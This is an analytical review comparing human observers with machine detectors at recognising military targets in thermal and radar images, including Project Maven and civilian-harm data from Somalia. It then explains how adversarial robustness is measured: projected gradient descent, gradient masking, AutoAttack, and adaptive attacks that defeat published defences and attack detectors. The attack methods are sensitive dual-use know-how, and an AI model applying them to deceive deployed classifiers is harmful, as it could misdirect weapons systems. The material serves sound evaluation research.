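In the summer of 1990, NATO teams at Mourmelon in France filmed vehicles with a long-wave thermal camera at distances from 4 kilometres down to 1. The vehicles were two types of tank, three types of armoured personnel carrier and one truck, plus camouflaged versions of three of these six. *Target Acquisition* (Valeton and Bijl, 1994) describes how the Dutch institute TNO used this footage to test human observers. The first of two experiments tested eight students and seven conscripts who served as carrier drivers or gunners.

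Training took four to five hours. The observers first studied close-up images, both visible-light and thermal, and practised until everyone named more than 95% of the thermal ones correctly. They then worked on vehicles at 1 to 1.35 kilometres and finally at all distances up to 4 kilometres, with feedback after each answer. After every session the trainers went through each man's confusion matrix with him. In an early session, one observer got 69% of his answers right and labelled several carriers as tanks. By the end he got 96% right and only occasionally mixed up two of the carriers.

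Some observers had begun to memorise the pictures instead of the vehicles. Valeton and Bijl used different images for the test and gave no feedback during it. A detector can also rely on memorised pictures when its test frames come from the same videos as its training frames.

In the test, the observers watched five-second clips on a 12-inch monitor in a dimly lit room. They could choose their viewing distance, which averaged about 80 centimetres, but couldn't adjust the contrast or brightness. They always knew where the vehicle would appear, so the scores don't measure searching, which can be the hardest part. In a single field trial at Mourmelon, observers had to find vehicles among trees and bushes on a ridge about 2 kilometres away. They found about half of the vehicles, and half of their reports were false alarms.

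The test was forced choice, so observers had to press one of six vehicle keys after every clip, even if they were guessing. Each answer gave two scores, one for identifying the vehicle and one for recognising its class. An observer who called a Leopard 2 an AMX-30 had failed to identify it but had correctly recognised it as a tank. Pressing keys at random would identify 17% of the vehicles and get the class right for a third of the tanks and half of the carriers, so a recognition score of 50% for carriers is no better than chance.

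A gunner in the field can wait until he feels sure. To imitate this, the observers also marked each answer as an identification, a recognition or only a detection, and Valeton and Bijl counted the first two as free reports. In some runs, observers who were forced to answer could identify a vehicle at more than twice the distance they could in free reports. A person's caution works much like the threshold on a classifier's score, so a classifier that must always pick a class is best compared with people who are also forced to choose.

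Observers varied considerably in how cautious they were. When a vehicle approached from far away, their first identification was correct 80% of the time and their first recognition 75%, but individual recognition percentages ranged from 55% to 97%. These percentages did not correlate significantly with skill. Students and conscripts did equally well under forced choice, but the students' first recognitions were correct 82% of the time and the conscripts' 69%. Valeton and Bijl conclude that the students were more cautious.

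They also dropped four of the 15 observers, who had failed to reach 70% for identification and 90% for recognition at the shortest distances. They justified this by noting that about 30% of trainees fail the corresponding military course. This is a fair way to estimate how qualified operators perform, but it raises the average, and readers who don't know about it will mistake the result for that of ordinary soldiers. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that prediction models still leave out differences between observers. In 1969, Hemingway and Erickson had already found individual scores between 50% and 97% in an experiment on letter and number recognition.

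### Observed and predicted distances

Valeton and Bijl compared their observers' results with predictions from TARGAC, a US Army program that relied on the Johnson criteria. The weather at Mourmelon was so clear that the predictions depended only on the height of the vehicle and the resolution of the camera. For a vehicle of average height, the program predicted 50% recognition at 1.7 kilometres. The observers' recognition distances were on average 1.8 times the predicted distances, which would be about 3 kilometres for that vehicle.

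The test procedure may explain some of the gap, since forced answers include lucky guesses and the weakest observers were no longer included. The program's use of height alone explains more of it, since a version that also used width lowered the average ratio to about 1.3.

Neither version could predict the distance for a particular vehicle on a particular run, where the ratio of observed to predicted distance ranged from 0.9 to 3.6. The variation came mainly from the ground behind the vehicle. One vehicle was easy to identify at 3.9 and 2.4 kilometres but extremely difficult at 3.6, at 2.6 to 3.0 and at 2.0, where it blended into its surroundings. On a second track, 60 to 200 metres from the first, observers had little trouble with it at any distance. Nets over the hot parts made no real difference for two of the three camouflaged vehicles, but they made the third hard to recognise beyond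 about 2 kilometres instead of 3.5.

The dips mostly disappeared when observers saw the clips in order, as if the vehicle were approaching, because they kept their earlier answer whenever the current image was poor. A score on shuffled single images therefore understates how well a gunner can recognise a vehicle he has been watching for several minutes.

The later TTP metric would probably miss these effects too, because it also describes the background by a single average brightness. In a test where 11 people looked for towers, Zhang and colleagues found that the formula predicted nearly 100% detection in the easiest cases, but the observers detected fewer towers because of clutter such as telephone poles and light posts.

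### Nine kinds of people

By 2010 the US Army was more worried about telling fighters from civilians than about telling tanks apart. Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues, in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, measured *V*₅₀ for this task at the army's night-vision laboratory. Seven actors dressed as nine kinds of people: a US soldier, a US marine, a foreign soldier, two kinds of insurgent, a militiaman, a local inhabitant, a labourer and a reporter. The civilians carried objects in the same positions as the fighters' weapons. For example, an insurgent might carry a grenade launcher on his shoulder, the labourer a stack of pipes and the reporter a camera.

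Each actor walked in a square for about ten seconds while several cameras filmed him from one distance. The laboratory then blurred the footage to six to eleven levels, depending on the camera, to vary the detail the observers could see. Most observers were serving military personnel. After a briefing, they had to score at least 95% on a qualification test with a different actor. The briefing and test together took less than an hour. In the experiment, they chose among the nine answers and could take as long as they liked, but each video played only once.

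Boettcher and colleagues corrected the scores for guessing before fitting the curve. Random answers would be right one time in nine, and they assumed that even experts level off at 90%:

corrected score = (raw score − 1/9) / (0.9 − 1/9)

The correction raises a raw score of 74% to 80% and a raw score of 90% to 100%. Classifier accuracies are not normally corrected this way, so a comparison with a machine needs the raw human scores.

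| Camera | Video, day | Video, night | Still, day | Still, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wave thermal | 16 | 24 | 63 | 56 |
| Mid-wave thermal | 17 | 23 | not tested | not tested |
| Short-wave infrared | 11 | 13 | 52 | 50 |

The table gives *V*₅₀, so higher numbers mean a harder task. With the long-wave camera by day, observers needed about four times as many resolved cycles for a still image as for a video, so they would have to be about four times closer, other things being equal. The videos showed the person moving and from all sides, while each still showed only his front or his left side, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of movement and extra views. But the results suggest that testing people on stills, as most classifiers are tested, puts them at a disadvantage compared with their normal work.

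*V*₅₀ also depends on how the experimenters define contrast. The night-time thermal images had more contrast than the standard formula can handle. Using an adjusted formula lowered the long-wave *V*₅₀ for video from 24 to 18, although the observers' answers were the same. Boettcher and colleagues do not say how many observers took part.

### Analysts and radar images

Analysts who search radar images have to decide whether a target is present, so they can raise false alarms as well as miss targets. Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, tested image analysts in conditions as close as possible to their real work and reported the results as ROC curves. They also measured target contrast and background clutter, which together accounted for most of the variation in the probability of detection,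 so much depended on the target's surroundings, as at Mourmelon.

Experimenters often ask people for a confidence rating, because a person doesn't produce a numerical score with a threshold to adjust. Matzen, Haass and colleagues, in *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, used a scale from 1 (sure there is no target) to 4 (sure there is one). Counting only the 4s as alarms gives one point on a ROC curve, counting the 3s as well gives a second, and so on.

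Matzen and colleagues studied how much experience matters by testing eight professional radar analysts, eight people who regularly worked with radar images but were not analysts (mostly engineers), and eight novices. Each participant had up to 45 seconds for each of 20 scenes, half of which contained a target. A second image beside each scene showed what had changed since an earlier radar pass.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
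|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 seconds |
| Experienced non-analysts | 70.0% | 14.5 seconds |
| Novices | 56.9% | 22.4 seconds |

Guessing would give 50%, so the novices had learned very little from their instructions. The two experienced groups did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy, but the analysts were clearly faster. A ten-second limit might well have widened the gap in accuracy. The groups were small, so all the percentages are rough.

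### Training and forgetting

The TNO observer who reached 96% in training had to learn six vehicles and answered by pressing one of six labelled keys. *Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System (TAATS)* (Heuckeroth, Smith and Shope, 1988) describes a much harder test for soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. They spent about four hours over three days learning 30 vehicles, then had to write down the name of the vehicle on each of 60 slides. A day after the course, they named 16% correctly. The slides were ordinary pictures because the army had a separate course for thermal images.

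The soldiers also marked each vehicle as friend or threat, which Heuckeroth and colleagues call "recognition". The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 60 for the 48 soldiers who took all three tests.

| | One day after training | About three weeks | About six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle named | 9.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Friend or threat | 40.1 | 35.9 | 37.9 |

In less than three weeks they lost over 40% of their score for naming vehicles. Random guessing would give about 30 correct answers on the friend-or-threat question, so their advantage over chance on that question shrank from ten slides to six. An army can't assume that the effects of one course will last, even if it only cares about telling friend from threat.

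The partial recovery after six weeks is odd because the soldiers had received no further lessons. Heuckeroth and colleagues noticed that a Texas National Guard division had come to Fort Hood for exercises in July, bringing several of the vehicles in the test. When they removed those vehicles and two others present at the base from the analysis, the improvement was no longer significant. The soldiers had apparently learned a little vehicle identification from seeing the vehicles around the base.

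Soldiers improved further when they took the course a second time. Nineteen soldiers took it twice, three or six weeks apart. On average, they named 1.1 slides before the first course and 7.3 after it, then 5.1 before the second and 12.1 after it. Extrapolating from these two rounds, Heuckeroth and colleagues estimated that soldiers would need eight or nine rounds to name 80% of the slides.

Scores on thermal images also depend on training. Dyer and O'Kane write that the army once lacked proper teaching material for thermal sights. Soldiers' scores on a thermal test at that time would have reflected their lack of training as well as the limits of human vision.

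Soldiers with higher aptitude scores also did better. At Fort Hood, those with at least 110 points on the army's general technical test named 10.9 slides on average over the three tests, and those with fewer than 89 points named 4.1. That gap is larger than the average loss in the first three weeks after training.

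## Comparing people and machines on images nobody has attacked

A day after training, the soldiers at Fort Hood named 16% of the vehicles on their slides, while Rodger and colleagues' network labelled 97.7% of its thermal images correctly. These scores can't be compared fairly, because the soldiers had to recall one of 30 names and the network chose among six classes. Most published comparisons of people and machines contain mismatches like this, though usually less obvious ones. Two scores are comparable only if six things match.

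| What must match | How a mismatch can arise |
|---|---|
| Pixels | People see a smaller or dimmer copy of the machine's image |
| Permitted answers | One side chooses among six classes, the other among 30 types |
| Training | One side has practised on these targets or this kind of image |
| Viewing time | People get a glimpse in the test but several seconds at work |
| Context | One side sees a single image, the other a video or a second sensor |
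| Scoring of false alarms | Only one side loses marks for reporting a bush as a tank |

Training is the hardest of the six conditions to match. A person has spent decades seeing vehicles in fog and at dusk, while a network may have processed more pictures of tanks in an afternoon than a soldier sees in a career. Experimenters can at least give both the same practice on the test's targets and type of image, and report what else each has learned from. No published comparison on military images seems to meet all six conditions.

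### Degraded photographs

The best-matched experiments use everyday photographs. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave people and three networks the same pictures, degraded in twelve ways that included blur, noise and reduced contrast. The networks had learned 1,000 classes, too many for a person to choose from, so the experimenters grouped the networks' answers into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and truck, and gave people the same 16 to click on. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, because the experimenters wanted them to process it in roughly a single pass, as these networks do.

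People and networks recognised intact photographs about equally well. As the pictures got worse, the networks' accuracy dropped faster than people's for nearly every type of degradation. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on degraded pictures, and the result reversed, but only for the type of degradation in the training set. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, beat people on that noise. It still did badly when every pixel's brightness changed by a random amount, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

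Newer models have since replaced those networks. In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Geirhos and another team tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models, which had trained on much larger image collections, beat people on most of the sets. They also made mistakes on different pictures than people did. People again saw each picture only briefly, so the result does not cover an analyst who can study an image for ten seconds.

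### People lost in the mountains

Mountain rescuers search for missing people with thermal cameras on drones, a task close to that of a military drone operator. Büttner, Führer and colleagues (2026) compare people and detectors on such images in *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* ("SAR" here means search and rescue, not radar). They trained five kinds of detector on AIResQ, a new collection of 9,788 thermal images, and on several older collections. The test set was 1,988 drone images from rescue operations and exercises, in which the average person is only about 10 pixels high. The best detector, a version of YOLOv8 trained on AIResQ, reached an average precision of 55%. No detector trained on another collection got above 31%.

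To measure human performance, Büttner and colleagues divided the test images into ten random sets of about 200. Five rescue team members who knew thermal drone images and five people who had never searched a thermal image each took one set. They had ten seconds per image to draw a box around anything that might be a person. The researchers then plotted each participant's precision and recall against the detector's precision-recall curve. All ten participants scored above the curve, so each raised fewer false alarms than the detector would at a threshold that found the same share of people.

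This design meets several of the conditions. Both sides had the same single images and the same task, the viewing time is known, and false alarms counted against both. Its weak point is the rule for what counts as a hit, which may explain some of the human lead. A participant's box had to overlap the annotator's by only 10%, a sensible allowance for people quickly drawing boxes around tiny figures. The detector's 55% was scored with the usual requirement of 50%, and Büttner and colleagues do not say whether they redrew its curve at 10%. An average figure in these images is about 8 pixels wide and 10 high. If a box of that size sits two pixels too far right and two too low, the overlap is 43% of the two boxes' combined area. That box would count as a hit for a participant, but as both a miss and a false alarm for the detector under the 50% rule.

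Büttner and colleagues also picked the detector that had scored best on the same test images, which tends to inflate its measured performance, but it still did worse than all ten people.

The experienced participants were only slightly better than the others. Matzen and colleagues found a much larger gap between professional radar analysts and novices. Perhaps people need less practice to spot a warm figure on a hillside than to read a radar image. But each group had only five participants and each person saw different images, so a moderate benefit from experience could easily have gone unnoticed.

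The detector needed about three milliseconds per image, or about six seconds for the whole test set. One person working at ten seconds per image would need five and a half hours. Each participant worked for roughly half an hour, which is probably too short to show the fatigue that sets in during a real search. But detectors can do much worse in the field than in a test. Büttner and colleagues cite a search for a lost hiker in Japan where two networks that had looked promising in the laboratory mistook tree trunks and rocks for people and missed members of the search party who were visible to the human eye.

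The experiment is good evidence that people can still outperform a detector trained to find small human figures in thermal images. It has limited relevance to military targets, because missing hikers want to be found and the participants only had to detect people, not tell a soldier from a farmer.

### Towers at long range

Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about thermal images. Their 11 observers clicked on every tower they could find in 150 near-infrared and long-wave thermal images from around Orlando, Florida, which contained 145 towers, with zero to four per image. The observers sat 50 centimetres from the screen, had no time limit and could correct their clicks before moving on. Using the army's *V*₅₀ model, Zhang and colleagues calculated that people detect half the towers at 3.38 kilometres in near-infrared images and at 1.37 kilometres in long-wave images. They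 attribute the shorter distance mainly to Florida's humid air, which absorbs long-wave radiation.

The near-infrared figure is the less certain of the two. The team could not photograph any towers between 2 and 6 kilometres away, so the 3.38-kilometre figure is interpolated. Zhang and colleagues also shrank the near-infrared images to about a sixth of their original width and height, to match the thermal camera, before the observers saw them. This makes the comparison between the two cameras fairer but understates what a person could do with the full image. The score of a detector given the original near-infrared images would not be comparable with these observers' scores.

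The machine in the comparison was a YOLOv4 detector from the team's earlier work, trained on 264 long-wave images. In a first test on 90 images, it missed five towers and raised seven false alarms, which Zhang and colleagues report as an accuracy of 87%. They did not count false alarms for the human observers, so clicking on every telephone pole and chimney would not have lowered an observer's score. If the detector's false alarms had also gone uncounted, its accuracy would have been 94%.

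In a second test, the images were taken from a moving car and showed 157 towers. The detector missed 49 of them, nearly a third, and most of the missed towers had trees or power cables in front of or behind them.

Zhang and colleagues used this second test to argue that the detector outperforms people beyond about 1,100 metres. They plotted the detector's confidence against distance, counting each missed tower as zero, and laid the result over the curve for human detection. They averaged the detector's confidence only over towers against a clear sky, but fitted the human curve to answers about all the towers, including those among poles and trees. This favours the detector. Using confidence instead of a detection rate probably works against it, since a detector that found every tower with a confidence of 0.6 would appear on the plot to have found 60% of them. The plot does not show which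 effect is larger.

The detector may well be better than people at picking out faint towers in thermal images. Software can use small differences in brightness that are hard to see on a screen, and Zhang and colleagues expect machines to have the greatest advantage when an image lacks contrast rather than resolution. Their detector also had very little training, so a better-trained one could do better. But the people and the detector were tested on different images, and the experimenters measured different things, so 1,100 metres is not a reliable estimate of the distance at which machines begin to outperform people.

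### Soldiers and Project Maven

Neither experiment involved soldiers or tanks. The most widely repeated figures on soldiers identifying tanks concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI and later extended to satellite images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software is closer to 60%, dropping to about 30% in snow. The figures come from a feature by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bloomberg Businessweek's newsletter *AI warfare is here* (29 February 2024) introduced the feature with a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket destroyed the tank.

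Other outlets have repeated the percentages, but nobody seems to have published the test behind them. The numbers of soldiers and images, the distances and the viewing time are unknown. It is also unknown whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same images. The soldiers used several kinds of imagery, which may have given them context that the software lacked.

The phrase "84% of the time" is also ambiguous. A soldier who finds 84 of 100 tanks but also reports 50 bushes as tanks has a recall of 84% and a precision of 63%. If the reported figure is recall, it does not count false alarms such as the bushes. The reported figures also include no score for soldiers in snow, which might make the task harder for them too. Comparing their 84% with the software's 30% would therefore compare people in ordinary conditions with a machine in bad ones.

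The drop in snow is the most believable part of the report, because similar drops have turned up elsewhere in the project. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Maven, mentions models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Tanks with their turrets blown off caused trouble in Ukraine. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions.

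The developers in Probasco's account worked in 90-day cycles. If they kept that pace, the software has changed about eleven times since Bloomberg's report, and the 60% describes a system that no longer exists. No newer comparison with soldiers appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", which is too vague to compare with 84%. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), a detailed explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes the platform on which soldiers see the software's detections, but gives no figure for how often those detections are right. US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

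Even a well-documented comparison of soldiers with software would not show how well they perform together. According to CSIS, people review and validate the labels that Maven's software proposes. Suppose that the soldiers' 84% and the software's 60% are both recalls on the same tanks, and that people search the images themselves as well as checking the labels. If the misses are unrelated, only about 6% of the tanks escape both. If the software misses every tank that the soldiers miss, 16% escape, and the software adds only speed. The two averages cannot show which case is closer to the truth. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, mentions a raid in which an algorithm noticed somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human observers had seen. This suggests that the misses do not coincide completely.

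Human review only reduces false alarms if people take the time to look. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that speed, the person and the software together could make much the same errors as the software alone.

### Strikes in Somalia

Since the military does not publish test results, some critics have looked at what happened to civilians after Maven was introduced. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike in the table are calculated.

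| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase in deaths. Maven may have contributed to the rise in strikes, since one of the programme's aims was to find more targets faster, but software can lead to more strikes without making more mistakes per image.

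The toll per strike also rose, and any of several changes could have caused this, however accurate the software was. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny, this loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

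December 2017 is not a clear starting point either, because, according to Kraus, the special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven supported, so outsiders cannot tell which strikes used it. The number of deaths is also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars put the possible number of civilian deaths up to 6,800% higher.

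Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. That is a reasonable answer to those who say it did, but the counts do not show that the software caused more harm either, and they do not measure how often it identified images correctly.

A correct detection can still lead to harm, as a strike in Syria illustrates. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost his right arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Under the usual scoring of detectors, the software's detection was correct because a vehicle was there.

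## Projected gradient descent and the measurement of robustness

Fog, snow and distance lower a classifier's accuracy incidentally, whereas an adversary looks for the alteration that lowers it most. A tester therefore has to look for that alteration too, and a poor search makes the classifier seem more robust than it is. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD).

Researchers have developed projected gradient descent mainly on three public sets of ordinary images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and frogs, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The method applies to any image given to a network as numbers, but percentages measured on photographs do not predict results on thermal or radar images.

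### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Public benchmarks mostly count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, even a T-72 labelled "T-62", which would leave the crew in almost as much danger. An army that wants to draw fire onto decoys needs a targeted attack, such as one that makes the software label a truck as a tank. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) call both kinds evasion, because they alter the images shown to a trained model, and distinguish them from poisoning,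 in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and uses them to compute the perturbation. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes it on another model and hopes that it also works on this one. The two kinds of attack can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and fell to 50.0% under a white-box attack. Perturbations transferred from a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, while those from an ordinary version of the same network reduced it only slightly, to 86.0%.

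Carlini and colleagues recommend that testers assume a fully informed attacker, as cryptographers do, because designs rarely stay secret. This assumption is plausible for weapons, since an enemy who captures a drone may be able to read the classifier's weights from it.

The perturbation budget is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 or 4 brightness steps. In a 14-bit thermal image, 4/255 of the range would be about 257 steps. Other tests limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which moves each value by only about 2.3 steps if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Robustness figures for different budgets are therefore not comparable. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but the limits are precise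 enough for different teams to test the same claim.

### The PGD update

PGD starts from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget, and then repeats one update:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

- *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, and *y* is its correct label.
- θ stands for the classifier's weights, which stay fixed.
- *L* is the loss, usually the same one that developers reduce in training.
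- ∇ₓ *L* is the gradient. It shows, for each pixel, how the loss would respond to a small change in that pixel.
- "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 for brighter and −1 for darker.
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection. It moves any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value, and keeps all values between black and full brightness.

For example, a pixel might have an original brightness of 100, with a budget of 4 brightness levels and a step size of 2. The random start puts it at 101. The gradient points towards a brighter pixel, so the first update moves it to 103. The second would move it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the third update moves it to 102.

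For a classifier that is a plain weighted sum, a tester can calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose the score for "tank" leads the runner-up by 0.6, and the absolute values of the weights behind this lead add up to 40. Moving every pixel against the sign of its weight, by the full budget of 4/255, shifts the lead by

40 × 4/255 ≈ 0.63

and the label flips, although no pixel has moved more than 4 steps in 255. With a budget of 3/255 the largest possible shift is 0.47, so the label is safe against every attack within that budget.

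A neural network does not allow this calculation because its gradient changes as the pixels change. A single large step follows a direction that may soon be out of date, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 56.1% after one large step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

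Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 540 of those. It still labels 360 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 36%. The attack success rate is 540 out of 900, or 60%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because the 100 images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack count against its robust accuracy but are left out of the attack success rate.

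A worse classifier can have a lower attack success rate. If it classifies 450 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 90 of them, its robust accuracy is also 36%, but the success rate is only 20%. It looks three times as resistant, although it is right equally often under attack and only half as often without one. The same can happen in a comparison with people, because an observer who recognises few of the original images has few correct answers that an attack could change.

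Some researchers count an attack as successful whenever the classifier's answer changes, even from one wrong class to another. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which images it includes.

### Why the true figure can only be lower

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of images it names correctly under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test them all. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a budget of 4 steps in either direction allows each value up to nine settings, so the number of permitted images has more than 140,000 digits.

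Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but a better search might succeed where an attack has failed. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with increasing effort, allowing changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
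| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network was the same throughout, so the four points between the first row and the last reflect only the effort of the search.

Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, at least for particular images. RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, just below the 32.64% measured by attacking it. The true figure lies between the two, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Networks without such proofs appear to do far better on both attacked and unaltered images.

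Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because, when they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better perturbations. This has held up fairly well for their own networks, where later attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 45.8% to about 44%. For many other networks, PGD greatly overestimated robustness.

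### Hidden gradients

PGD fails to find existing adversarial images when the gradient does not lead towards them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

A classifier might give an image raw scores of 3 for tank, 2 for personnel carrier and 1 for truck. Multiplying all its raw scores by 1,000 does not change its answer on any image, but it raises the share for "tank" from 0.67 to a value so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the other shares to 0. The loss and its gradient for every pixel are then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The image stays at its random starting point, and the tester records a correct answer.

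Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network with this defect. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under a version of PGD with the usual loss, but better attacks reduced it to 40.2%. The network's developers had reported 43.2% under attack, so they had evidently not relied on the usual loss.

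Other defences break the gradient up instead of flattening it. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer passes on only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps, and the gradient at an image describes the loss only up to the nearest jump. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless to an attacker.

### AutoAttack

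Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Users don't need to adjust it, which removes a common source of error. The table shows how each attack performed on a k-winners-take-all network for CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 79.3%. The network's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | Follows the gradient and adjusts its own step size | 40.0% |
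| Auto-PGD, rescaled loss | Does the same towards nine wrong classes in turn | 32.3% |
| FAB | Seeks the smallest change that reaches another class | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack | Counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds | 18.5% |

Auto-PGD begins with steps twice the size of the budget. It halves them when too few steps raise the loss or when progress stops, and then continues from the best image found so far. The rescaled loss deals with the problem of inflated scores. In its basic form it is

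−(*z*_correct − *z*_best other) / (*z*_highest − *z*_third)

where *z* stands for a raw score. For scores of 3, 2 and 1 it equals −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so its gradient does not vanish.

FAB failed on every image here, which shows the risk of relying on one attack. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, did better than the three attacks that use gradients. That should not happen if the gradients are informative, because gradient-based attacks have more information.

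Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers, excluding those with random elements. It produced a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. A robust accuracy from before 2020 that was measured only with PGD is best treated as provisional.

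### Attacks fitted to one defence

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and its creators recommend it as a minimum test. RobustBench now lists a robust accuracy of 7.4% for the same k-winners-take-all network, which testers reached mostly by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

An attacker who studies how a defence works can often do better still. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences and found all of them weaker than reported, even though the designers of nearly all had already tested them with attacks tailored to the defence. Against another k-winners-take-all network, the team averaged the gradient at each step over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. This smoothed out the jumps and cut robust accuracy from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

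Another of the 13 defences tried to detect attacked images by adding noise and rejecting those whose scores changed unusually. Ordinary attacks stand out under this check because they either push the classifier to extreme confidence or stop at the border between two classes. The claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its raw scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, and none once the attack also accounted for the added noise. A military system that labels suspicious images "unknown" would need testing against attacks of this kind, because an attacker can design an image to avoid suspicion as well as to get the wrong label.

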